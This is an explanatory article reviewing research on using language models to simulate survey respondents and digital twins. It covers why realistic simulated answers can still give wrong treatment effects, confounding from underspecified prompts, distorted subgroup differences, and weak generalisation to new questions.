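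Errors of this kind can exaggerate effects or understate them. In the survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected, GPT-4's simulated effects were about twice the real ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports the opposite for A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of, for example, a headline. On data from the website Upworthy, uncorrected model outputs recovered only 39 per cent of the human effect. Spotify's blog post about the paper, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, warns that a company relying on such outputs would underestimate the value of its new features and might drop good ones.

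These two results rule out a single correction for all simulations. Halving the simulated effects would be about right for the survey experiments, but would leave the Upworthy estimate at a fifth of the true effect. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* shows that simulated and human outcomes don't need identical distributions if researchers first calibrate the model's outputs to human data. But it calls a test on simulated responses "correct only by assumption" even after calibration, whereas random assignment makes a test on people correct by design.

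### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

The arithmetic shows what can go wrong, but in practice simulators with more accurate answers might still tend to give more accurate effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this by measuring both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated responses. They used an international experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either no intervention or one of 11 about climate change, such as a message about the scientific consensus or a task of writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees (up to eight) that participants got planted by working on a task, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

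Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated every participant. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, political views and estimate of the scientific consensus, and the text of any intervention. Li and Ji measured how far each simulated answer was from the real one, and how far each simulated effect was from the one in the human experiment. For comparison, they used two simple regressions that predict answers from the same traits.

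| Average error, in points | Language models | Simple regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

On average, the models' error was 1.07 times the regressions' error for answers and 2.10 times for effects. A researcher who checked only the answers would have considered the two methods about equally good.

However, Li and Ji fitted the regressions to human answers from every condition, including each intervention, which gave them information about the effects that nobody has before running the experiment. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a regression could replace a language model where human data are missing. It still shows that two methods can predict answers with almost equal accuracy while one makes twice the error on effects.

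#### Choosing a prompt for realism

Li and Ji also tested what happens when researchers choose a prompt by how realistic its answers are. They tried several prompts on 5,093 people from the control group, where there are no effects to measure, and kept two. One added the real answers of six similar people, and the other told the model to work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering.

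The prompt with examples gave the most accurate answers with all three models, with errors of 22.8 to 25.0 points. But it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, the error in the effect rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. The reasoning prompt had mixed results on answers, but it made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations. Its overall effect error was 5.4 to 5.8 points, not much higher than the regressions' error. A researcher who chose between the two prompts only by the accuracy of their answers would have chosen the worse one for estimating effects.

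The examples may have done harm because they came from people in the same condition as the simulated participant. The treatment and control prompts therefore contained different examples, so the simulated effect could include the influence of the examples as well as that of the intervention. This prompting method also relied on answers from people who had received the intervention, which a researcher would not have for a new experiment.

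Across the two prompts, three models and three outcomes, larger improvements in answers tended to go with larger increases in effect error (a rank correlation of −0.52). With only two prompts, this pattern mostly reflects how badly the prompt with examples did, so it is not good evidence that more realistic answers generally make effect estimates worse.

#### Countries and outcomes

The accuracy of a country's simulated answers also did little to predict the accuracy of its estimated effects. Across countries, the rank correlation between the error in the answers and the error in the effects was 0.10, where 1 would mean that both errors rank the countries in the same order. With GPT-4o-mini, three countries (Chile, China and Portugal) were among both the ten with the most accurate answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Two random lists of ten would share one or two.

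Noise in the human results probably lowers this correlation. Countries had, on average, only about 80 people in each condition. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25, chance alone would shift a country's measured effect by about 3 points on average. This noise matters less for the comparison of prompts, where some effect errors grew by 20 points or more.

The two kinds of error also had different sources. More than 90 per cent of the variation in answer error came from the choice of outcome, because tree planting was much harder to predict than beliefs. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent. For effect error, the prompt and its combination with the outcome accounted for between 21 and 65 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. A researcher could try several prompts, see hardly any change in answer error, and wrongly conclude that the choice of prompt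 didn't matter.

The models got the link between what people think and what they do wrong. Among the participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the examples and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt, even though the model answered the questions separately. Someone studying why concerned people often fail to act would find a much smaller gap between concern and action in the simulated data.

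Li and Ji suspected that the model was partly inferring behaviour from attitudes, so they rewrote three of the interventions. When they reversed the argument of a message about the scientific consensus, the simulated effect on belief changed as expected, and its overestimate fell by 4.5 points. The tree-planting results did not follow this pattern. For the same message, the bias rose by 3.5 points when they removed the persuasive content and fell by 1.3 points when they reversed the argument.

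The exaggerated link can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning prompt produced both the strongest link and the most accurate effects. Telling the model to infer attitudes and behaviour separately also increased the tree-planting error for all three interventions. Telling it that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one intervention, barely changed it for another and increased it by 8 points for the third.

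Two further climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship between how realistic the simulated answers were and how accurate the estimated effects were. All three datasets concern climate change, so the pattern may differ for topics where attitudes and behaviour are more closely linked.

#### What small, older models can show

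The three models were small and cheap even when they came out in 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Their results still refute the claim that realistic answers guarantee accurate effect estimates, because one counterexample is enough. But they can't show how large the errors would be with a current model. They also can't show whether a big improvement in answers would improve effect estimates, because all three models were about equally accurate on answers. A much better model might well reduce both errors.

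Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to small models. Park and colleagues built digital twins from interviews and surveys and ran them on a stronger model. The twins predicted participants' survey answers almost as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers, but they exaggerated the effects in five experiments almost fivefold.

### What the prompt leaves unsaid

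In an experiment on people, the researcher changes one thing, and everything else about the participants stays the same. A simulated participant is defined only by the prompt. The model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and it may do so differently when the treatment changes, so its errors can differ between conditions.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) varied the price of each of 40 supermarket products in 11 steps, from zero to twice the regular price. When they had GPT-4o-mini fill in details missing from the prompt, raising a product's price led the model to give higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. Changing today's price can't alter what a customer paid previously, so the model was in effect describing a different shopping trip at each price.

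The estimates of demand were implausible too. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people said they would buy a product as its price rose. In the simulation, the share of buyers first rose with the price and then fell, even when the unusual case of a zero price was excluded.

The associations that the model had learned are reasonable. Expensive drinks often do sit next to other expensive drinks, in shops whose customers expect to pay more. But a researcher who wants the effect of a price needs everything else to stay the same. The following made-up example shows how much this can matter:

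| Share of customers who buy | At $4 | At $6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary shop | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| In an expensive shop | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Experiment (90% in ordinary shops at both prices) | 62% | 32% | −30 points |
| Simulation (90% in ordinary shops at $4, 10% at $6) | 62% | 48% | −14 points |

The simulator in the last row correctly predicts what customers do in each kind of shop at each price. It still misses more than half of the effect, because the higher price also moves most of its simulated customers to the expensive shop. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something else that affects the outcome changes along with the treatment.

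Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at $6. Would you buy it?" could be about what customers do when someone sets the price to $6, or about what they do in situations where the price happens to be $6. The answers differ, so no model can get both right from the same prompt. A better model might interpret the prompt as describing an experiment and answer the first question. However, most of the text that models learn from describes prices that somebody chose for a reason, which favours the second reading.

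Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, for the same problem. In one example, two versions of a health coach talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may simulate him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the coaches or from the model having simulated two different men.

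To detect such changes, the researchers asked simulated people about things the treatment shouldn't affect, such as their race or citizenship. In one experiment, a leading statement came before a political survey question. In two others, a chatbot praised or criticised a book or film. For most models, the answers to these questions differed substantially between conditions before any adjustment.

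More capable models may not drift less. Lin and colleagues argue that drift follows from being good at inferring context, and the two models they expected to be weakest at this drifted very little in the film test. But one of those, the small Gemma 3, drifted the most in the political survey, so the evidence is mixed.

### Do fuller prompts help?

Specifying more details in the prompt partly helps. If the prompt states the customer's income, the type of shop and the price of the competing product, the model can't change them when the product's price changes. When Gui and Toubia added demographic details, the simulated demand curve improved but still didn't match the human one.

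Adding the competing price to the prompt caused a new problem. Simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competing product, and otherwise they didn't. Real shoppers often don't check the alternative, and they care about more than price. In a human study, a researcher can record the competing price and adjust for it afterwards without drawing shoppers' attention to it. In a simulation, the researcher has to put that price in the prompt, where it can affect the decision.

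Gui and Toubia found a similar limit with personal traits. They started with 14 demographic facts about each person and added other traits in stages, such as attitude to risk, financial literacy and personality, for a total of 30. The error in purchase rates fell and then rose. They suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. This explanation is plausible but not established, because longer prompts can make a model less accurate for other reasons.

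The choice of details in the prompt also matters. Lin and colleagues added them in small batches, using the same details in both conditions. In the political survey, adding region, income, education and marital status, traits typical of persona prompts, increased the drift for several models. Adding religion and questions closely related to the topic then reduced it. In the conversations about books and films, the method worked for many models but made little difference for others, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

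The estimated effects changed over the first few batches and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. The final estimates could still be wrong, because Lin and colleagues tested whether the simulated groups were comparable, not whether the effects matched those in people. They warn that adding details isn't guaranteed to remove all the bias, since some relevant trait always remains unspecified.

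Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experiment instead. Their prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tried, by 1 to 60 per cent or slightly more. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the share of buyers fell from 53 to 40 percentage points.

An error of 40 points is still far too large for setting a price. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do, so some of the improvement may have come from asking for a forecast instead of a role-play. Fine-tuning on the human survey helped much more. The fine-tuned model's error on a group of products left out of the training was 13 points with the original prompt and 11 with the prompt that described the experiment.

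## Does a match carry over to other questions, groups and dates?

A match often fails to carry over. One simulator came within about 2 points of a human poll on presidential approval but missed by almost 13 points on a less familiar question. Digital twins that had scored well in their first validation captured differences between people only weakly in new studies.

### New questions

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations doing badly, but its several published comparisons of human and simulated answers are useful because they cover many kinds of question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a simulator called THESEUS. THESEUS was off by 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and by 1.8 points on the "generic ballot", which asks which party people would support for Congress. But on newer or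 less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

The report's figure of roughly seven times worse compares the largest error with the smallest. The error here was 6.8 points with 500 simulated respondents, about three times the error on presidential approval, and 6.7 points with 5,000. Ten times as many respondents would cut purely random error by about two thirds, so nearly all of this error must be constant.

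Presidential approval is an easy question for a simulator because poll results are frequent and widely published, and a person's party nearly determines the answer. A model could do well because its training text included the polls or because it had learned how party relates to approval, but neither would help much with a question that no one has asked before. Validating a simulator requires questions with plenty of human data, which tend to be the ones that the model's training text covers best. Success on the most convenient benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence that the simulator will work in the target setting.

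Other Verasight reports found large errors on a wider range of subjects. *Synthetic Sampling Report II* includes an 11.3-point error on attitudes to immigration. Outside researchers submitted the questions for *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, by Morris and Leff, which makes it less likely that Verasight picked questions a model would fail. The company asked these questions of 2,000 US adults and a matching silicon sample from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. The simulated answers did not reproduce the human pattern on either political or non-political questions.

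Question format also mattered. When people could tick several options, simulated respondents almost never chose some of them. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, which gives Verasight's results question by question, highlights the options chosen by more than 5 per cent of people but fewer than 1 per cent of simulated respondents. A company using simulated responses to look for an unmet need among a small group of customers could miss it.

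Errors were larger still on consumer questions. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Morris and Leff report an average error of 19.8 points on product awareness, use and demand. The model greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee and how many buy particular brands. It also favoured well-known brands, as one would expect if it inferred a brand's sales from how often people write about it. Giving the model data on related behaviour reduced some of the errors.

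Companies that sell simulations report much better results. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives an average error of 3.3 points for its digital twins on "core" surveys of behaviour, such as shopping and media use. Only 19 of the more than 40 surveys it used for validation had an average error below 5 points, so the 3.3-point figure reflects its better results. The benchmarks were also figures published by organisations such as Gallup and Nielsen, so they may have been in a language model's training data.

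Researchers at Pew Research Center, a non-profit that polls the US public, too found that digital twins did a poor job of estimating the public mood. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared the twins with the Center's own high-quality polls. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins also made some answers look nearly universal when they were not. This type of error can do more damage than its size suggests. If 75 per cent of people support a policy and 98 per cent of twins do, the estimate gets the majority right but reduces the share who do not support it from 25 per cent to 2 per cent.

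Academic comparisons across tasks also show uneven results. SimBench, a benchmark from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, combines 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to economic choices and opinion surveys. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally common. The best model scored about 41. The extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant improved the match on questions where most people agree and worsened it where they disagree. A researcher could therefore get a good score by validating an assistant on questions with a clear majority answer, then use the assistant on divisive questions, where it does worse.

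### New studies of the same people

Digital twins allow a sharper test, because researchers can go back to the people the twins represent. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 1,784 participants from the Twin-2K-500 project, whose twins had scored 88 per cent of people's own consistency. The studies had 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. Each twin's prompt contained the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

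Peng and colleagues used the same accuracy measure as in the first validation. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| The same prompt for everyone | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

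The twins' accuracy advantage over random guessing was almost as large here (11.9 points) as in the first validation (12.6 points). But a model given no information about the individual beat random guessing by 10.5 points, so most of the advantage that carried over came from predicting how people answer in general. The original validation had no baseline that could have revealed this. The difference between full twins and simulators given only demographics was not statistically significant.

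The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people. Correlation can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulators based on demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is wrong by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

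Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations for their twins, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by predicting agreement with statements that almost everyone accepts. Someone who wants to know which customers will buy a product needs the correlation across people.

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distorted human answers:

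- They were too similar to the underlying model. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of its human counterpart, but by only 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information.
- They relied too heavily on demographic stereotypes. Their answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of simulators that had only the 14 demographic traits.
- They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
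- They leaned towards certain views. Twins trusted other people more than their counterparts did, were readier to pay taxes for healthcare and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- They were too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly and did not show some common biases in choosing between products.

People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, but they failed to show it in a new experiment on the same effect. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training data. Anyone who validated the twins only on the classic experiment would have concluded that they could be used to study defaults.

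Correlations were lower on political outcomes and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and higher on thinking skills and how people interact with technology. These patterns might eventually help researchers guess where a twin will work, but Peng and colleagues found them by exploring the data after the fact, so the patterns need testing on further studies.

These twins were also built from unusually good information. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that companies would more often build twins from data they already hold, such as customer records, loyalty programmes and repeat surveys. Loyalty card data may reveal a lot about someone's groceries but very little about their politics, so results from one kind of twin may not apply to the other.

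### Subgroups and the spread of answers

A simulator can match a poll's overall result and still be wrong about the groups within it. In Verasight's first report, which compared several models with a poll of 1,500 Americans, the average error for core demographic groups was about 8 points. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes errors of up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump, and an error of 30 points for one smaller group.

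Part of this error is noise in the human data. If an eighth of the 1,500 respondents were Black, the margin of error for that group would be about 7 points, and for a group of 20 people it would be about 22. A 30-point error in a tiny group is therefore weak evidence against the simulator. The 15-point error is harder to dismiss, particularly since Chapekis and colleagues also found that digital twins were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans.

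The result for Republicans contrasts with one from the *Nature* study of survey experiments, where GPT-4 predicted treatment effects slightly better in white and Republican samples. Both results can be true, because the *Nature* result concerns how opinions change rather than what they are. But someone who had seen only the experiments might have expected Republicans to be among the groups that can be simulated most reliably.

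Simulated answers also vary too little. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This may help explain why the twins were most accurate for moderates. If every twin's answer shifts towards the middle of the scale, accuracy falls least for people who were already near the middle.

Too little variation in simulated answers most affects the answers that few people give. In the first Verasight poll, about 3 per cent of people said they didn't know what they thought of the president, while the best model almost never gave that answer. That gap adds little to an average error. But on an unfamiliar policy, the share of people with no opinion could be one of the main things a pollster wants to find out.

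### Are differences between groups exaggerated or reduced?

Researchers disagree about the direction of the errors. Chapekis and colleagues found that digital twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the same for four models on the US General Social Survey and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. The models inflated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. On up to 41 per cent of the questions about values, they produced a split between groups that did not exist among people.

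Morris and colleagues found the opposite for political parties, where the simulated answers of each party's supporters were pulled towards an even split. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), which compares countries, found errors in both directions. Two collections of personas made countries look more alike than they are, while a third, called Cultural, made them look more different.

| | Groups compared | Simulated differences |
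|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | US demographic groups | Too large |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Groups within two surveys | Two to four times too large |
| Morris and colleagues | Supporters of US parties | Too small |
| *Cultural Divergence Preservation* | Countries | Too small or too large, depending on the personas |

One likely explanation is the size of the real gap between the groups. Suppose that 90 per cent of Republicans and 5 per cent of Democrats approve of a Republican president. That 85-point gap can grow by at most 15 points but can shrink by much more, so a simulator's errors will usually reduce it. On a question where the groups stand at 52 and 48 per cent, almost any sizeable error will widen the gap. A model that produced a 40-point party gap on every question would roughly halve the first gap and multiply the second by ten.

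The persona prompt also affects the answers. A prompt that stresses someone's nationality or party can lead the model to answer as a typical member of that group. If the prompt lists the same fact among dozens of others, or leaves it out, the answers may move back towards the model's usual ones. The results for countries fit this account, since changing the collection of personas reversed the direction of the error.

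The choice of measure can also produce opposite conclusions from the same answers. Here is an example on a 100-point scale:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Standard deviation within groups | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Simulator | 43 | 57 | 14 | 10 | 1.40 |

The simulator has narrowed the gap between the groups in points but widened it in standard deviations, because the answers within each group have become so alike. A pollster who reports average support by group would care about the gap in points, while a company that wants to know whether group membership predicts an individual's answer would care about the gap in standard deviations.

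These explanations fit the four sets of results, but the studies used different models, questions and personas, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes. As with treatment effects, no single correction would work for every simulation.

Such errors can also lead to bad decisions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tests what would happen if a team used simulated answers to decide which segment of the public to target. The team would have picked the wrong segment in half of the General Social Survey cases and most of the World Values Survey cases.

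Ordinary measures of fit may not reveal that a simulator has lost most of the differences between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* takes the real answers to the World Values Survey and moves every country by stages towards a common distribution. After 80 per cent of the move, each difference between countries is only a fifth of its original size, but the error in the altered answers is still only 6 per cent as large as that of the median language model. A researcher who ranked simulators by how closely they matched each country's answers would therefore put a simulator that produced these altered answers far ahead of the others.

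### Repeating a survey, and later dates

Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested the reliability and validity of simulated answers to a survey on plant-based alternatives to meat, as the research centre CRC TRR 190 describes in *Consistently Wrong* (2026). They ran the survey in three weekly waves, collecting three human samples and generating 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The data contain 11,648 observations and 123 variables.

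The study compared three ways of generating respondents. The simplest asks for a whole batch of respondents in a single prompt. An iterative method generates them in sequence. The third first creates a varied set of personas and then expands it into a larger sample. The scores below show how often results from one wave also held in another.

| | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Single batch | 0.59 |
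| Iterative | 0.75 |
| Varied personas, then expansion | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The best method was as consistent as the human samples, but average agreement with people was below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions. The human samples agreed well with each other, so noise in the human data can't explain much of this low agreement. Better methods of generating respondents mainly made the simulations more consistent with themselves.

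Three weeks is too short to show whether a simulator keeps up with changes in public opinion. Elections are a better test, since nobody knows the result beforehand and the outcome doesn't depend on the quality of another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls with averages of human polls from the same day in 14 races. The root mean square error on the margin between the two main candidates was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for the human polls.

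An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4 points in each candidate's share of the vote, so the simulated polls were still useful. The advantage of the human polls is also uncertain with only 14 races, because a single race that the simulation missed by 20 points and the polls by 3 would be enough to produce it. The result contradicts any claim that simulated polls were more accurate in these races, but it is weaker evidence of a general gap in accuracy than the errors on unfamiliar questions.

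The model can change between the validation and the use. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, rate 11 social and political groups from the viewpoint of different Americans. Its average ratings were close to those in the 2016–2020 American National Election Studies, but the results changed when the researchers repeated the exercise after an update to the model. A company that buys access to a commercial model may not control when it is updated, so last year's validation may have been done on a version that has since been replaced.

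The same study shows that simulated answers could match human averages and still give different relationships between variables. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an article for political campaigners by Allen Porter (2026), reports that 48 per cent of the relationships Bisbee and colleagues estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from the human ones. Nearly a third of those, or about 15 per cent of all the relationships, pointed in the opposite direction. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, so these figures can't be used to judge current models.

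### Have newer models narrowed the gaps?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on how much larger and newer models improve simulations. On SimBench, larger models came closer to human answers, with steady gains each time model size was multiplied. Vivalt's newest model forecast the results of unpublished experiments with about 30 per cent less squared error than an older one. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins now reach 87 per cent of people's own consistency, up from 85 per cent in the original study, a small gain given how much the underlying models have improved.

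Other tests found no improvement. Peng and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero, which reached a correlation of 0.23. Centaur, the model trained on human choices, did worse. Morris and colleagues report that newer models, combinations of models and live news did not make THESEUS more accurate, and sometimes made it less accurate. The inflated group differences in *When Synthetic Users Fail* appeared in all four models tested.

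The difference may arise partly because the tests require different abilities. Predicting an experiment's result has a correct answer, and AI companies train their models to find correct answers. Imitating a person often means giving a wrong or unusual answer in the right proportion of cases. A more knowledgeable model has more knowledge to suppress when it answers as someone who doesn't know how many countries there are in Africa. SimBench offers some support for this explanation, since more computation at the time of answering did not improve the simulations.

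The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and may simulate people better. But the twins that Park and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 5.5 still exaggerated experimental effects almost fivefold, so a user can't assume that a new model has solved the problem.

### When the errors of two groups cancel

Suppose a survey asks people whether they approve of the president, and a simulator makes each party's supporters look more evenly split than they are, as in the results of Morris and colleagues.

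| | People | Simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| Democrats | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Country with equal numbers of each | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| State with 70% Republicans | 66% | 60% | −6 |

This simulator's estimate would match a national poll exactly. Its estimate for the state is wrong by 6 points, although the question, date and model are the same, because the state has too few Democrats for the error among them to cancel the error among Republicans. For a survey of Republicans alone, such as a poll before a party primary, the error would be 15 points.

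## What reasons are there to expect a match to generalise?

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they have matched human results on many different tasks. Both facts make it more likely that a match will generalise to a new case. But researchers can't tell from these facts which new cases those will be, and intuition about which cases are similar is unreliable.

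Heuristic validation relies on a short argument that researchers rarely write out:

1. The simulator agreed with people on cases A.
2. The target case B is like A.
3. Therefore, the simulator will probably agree with people on B.

Researchers usually present evidence for the first premise and leave the second unstated. Any two cases are alike in some ways, but the second premise supports the argument only if the cases are alike in whatever makes the simulator right or wrong. To a pollster, a question about presidential approval and one about an unfamiliar policy have a lot in common, since both are political and can be put to the same people on the same day. Yet the simulator THESEUS did well on the first kind and much worse on some of the second kind.

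The second premise would be unnecessary if A were a random sample from a list of cases that includes B, but researchers mostly want simulators for cases outside any such list. Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers who tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments, says in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) that users need to know whether their case is close enough to those on which the model has been validated. He thinks that in most instances they can't yet be confident that it is.

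### The argument from training text

In an early case for simulated participants, *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgements and average human judgements. They explained this by saying that models learn from so much human expression that they can "indirectly capture millions of human minds" (quoted in D'Alessandro and Thompson's *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*). Dillion and colleagues did not propose replacing people straight away. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* notes that they acknowledged models have trouble representing different populations and capturing how much people vary.

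Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, develop the same idea. Online text exposes a model to the perspectives and styles of many social groups, so a researcher can prompt it to answer as a member of one of them. According to Hullman and colleagues, Kozlowski and Evans suggest that agreement in one setting may be enough to justify using models in others where human data are hard or impossible to get. But they also list nine characteristics of current models that are likely to make simulations less realistic, including uniform answers, a bias towards socially acceptable answers, a lack of sensory experience and a poor sense of time.

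This argument supports the second premise. If a model learned about both A and B from the same body of text, whatever made it right about A may also make it right about B. How much support the argument gives depends on how much of the text is relevant to B, which researchers usually can't check. Text also records what people say, which may differ from what they do.

A model that matches one human result can fail to match a closely related one. D'Alessandro and Thompson describe a study by Abdurahman and colleagues that asked GPT-3.5, the model with the 0.95 correlation, for judgements in six areas of morality. Judgements about purity and loyalty were positively correlated in the human sample but negatively correlated in the model's answers. A psychologist who trusted the model because it matched average moral judgements would have been wrong about how judgements in these two areas relate.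 GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models could have the same problem.

### What a record of success is worth

Success on many varied tasks is also evidence, but its strength depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Suppose a simulator gets the direction of the effect right in 20 out of 20 political survey experiments. If the next experiment comes from the same source, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the simulator's failure rate is below 14 per cent. That limit does not apply to an experiment from a different source, such as a study of shopping.

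The 20 successes are also less evidence than they seem that accuracy carries over from one kind of study to another. All 20 are the same kind of study, so they count as a single case for that question. Answering it takes examples of simulators that did well on one kind of study and were then tested on others, and there are far fewer of those. Anthis and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of simulation, say that researchers have mostly tested simulators with common accuracy measures, well-established questionnaires and well-studied populations.

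Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 comparisons between models and people, three of which tested simulators on data the models could not have seen. Of these three, only the study by Hewitt and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with people's predictions of the same results. After adjustment for measurement error, the correlation with the actual effects was 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for members of the public recruited online. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83 per cent of the variation, although Anthis and colleagues describe the correlations themselves as shares of the variation predicted.

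People with no special training could therefore predict most of the differences between these effects. Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt and colleagues didn't report how GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, which are the most useful for making discoveries. A simulator could score well overall by predicting what people already expect, and that score would give little reason to trust it when it predicts something surprising.

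### Are the faults tractable?

Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations face five challenges and that researchers can overcome all of them.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Answers vary too little | In a game of choosing a number from 11 to 20, models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17 |
| Bias | The simulation misrepresents particular groups | Simulated US pharmacists would be mostly men if a model relied on an old stereotype, but 60 per cent are women |
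| Sycophancy | The model is too agreeable | GPT-4 trusts other players more than people do |
| Alienness | Human-like results come from a process unlike a person's | Models reproduce broad patterns of personality but do worse on individual questions |
| Generalisation | Accuracy falls in unfamiliar settings | A simulator tested on US adults may fail on a less-studied population |

They have practical suggestions for the first three, such as adding interviews to the prompt, fine-tuning on social science data, and asking the model to forecast as an expert instead of playing a participant. They expect substantial progress from these methods, but say the methods may not fully solve alienness and generalisation. These two challenges matter most for the second premise. Jacy Anthis told Miller that solving them may take a general theory of how language models work, which doesn't exist yet.

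One reason for optimism is that minds and models may converge, because both develop under pressure to represent the world accurately and efficiently. However, this is a better reason to expect good forecasts than good simulations, because a simulator has to reproduce people's mistakes and is wrong if it generalises better than they do. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) conclude that AI systems generalise by the same mechanisms as people but abstract patterns differently, often with better results.

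A stronger reason is that models can learn from more and more data on behaviour, including purchases and movements. Anthis and colleagues argue that even if models can only interpolate between cases they have seen, this may come to cover most of what social scientists want to study. That could well happen for everyday shopping, but it is less likely for a product unlike anything on sale or for opinions about an event that has just happened. Companies and pollsters have the most to gain from simulating cases like these.

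### Illusions of generalisability

Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, warn that simulated participants could entrench practices that already narrow the field, although supporters hope they will let researchers study a wider range of people. They also warn that researchers could come to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. For example, a psychologist might validate a simulator on American students, run it with personas from 60 countries and report that an effect is universal, even though all the human evidence came from one country.

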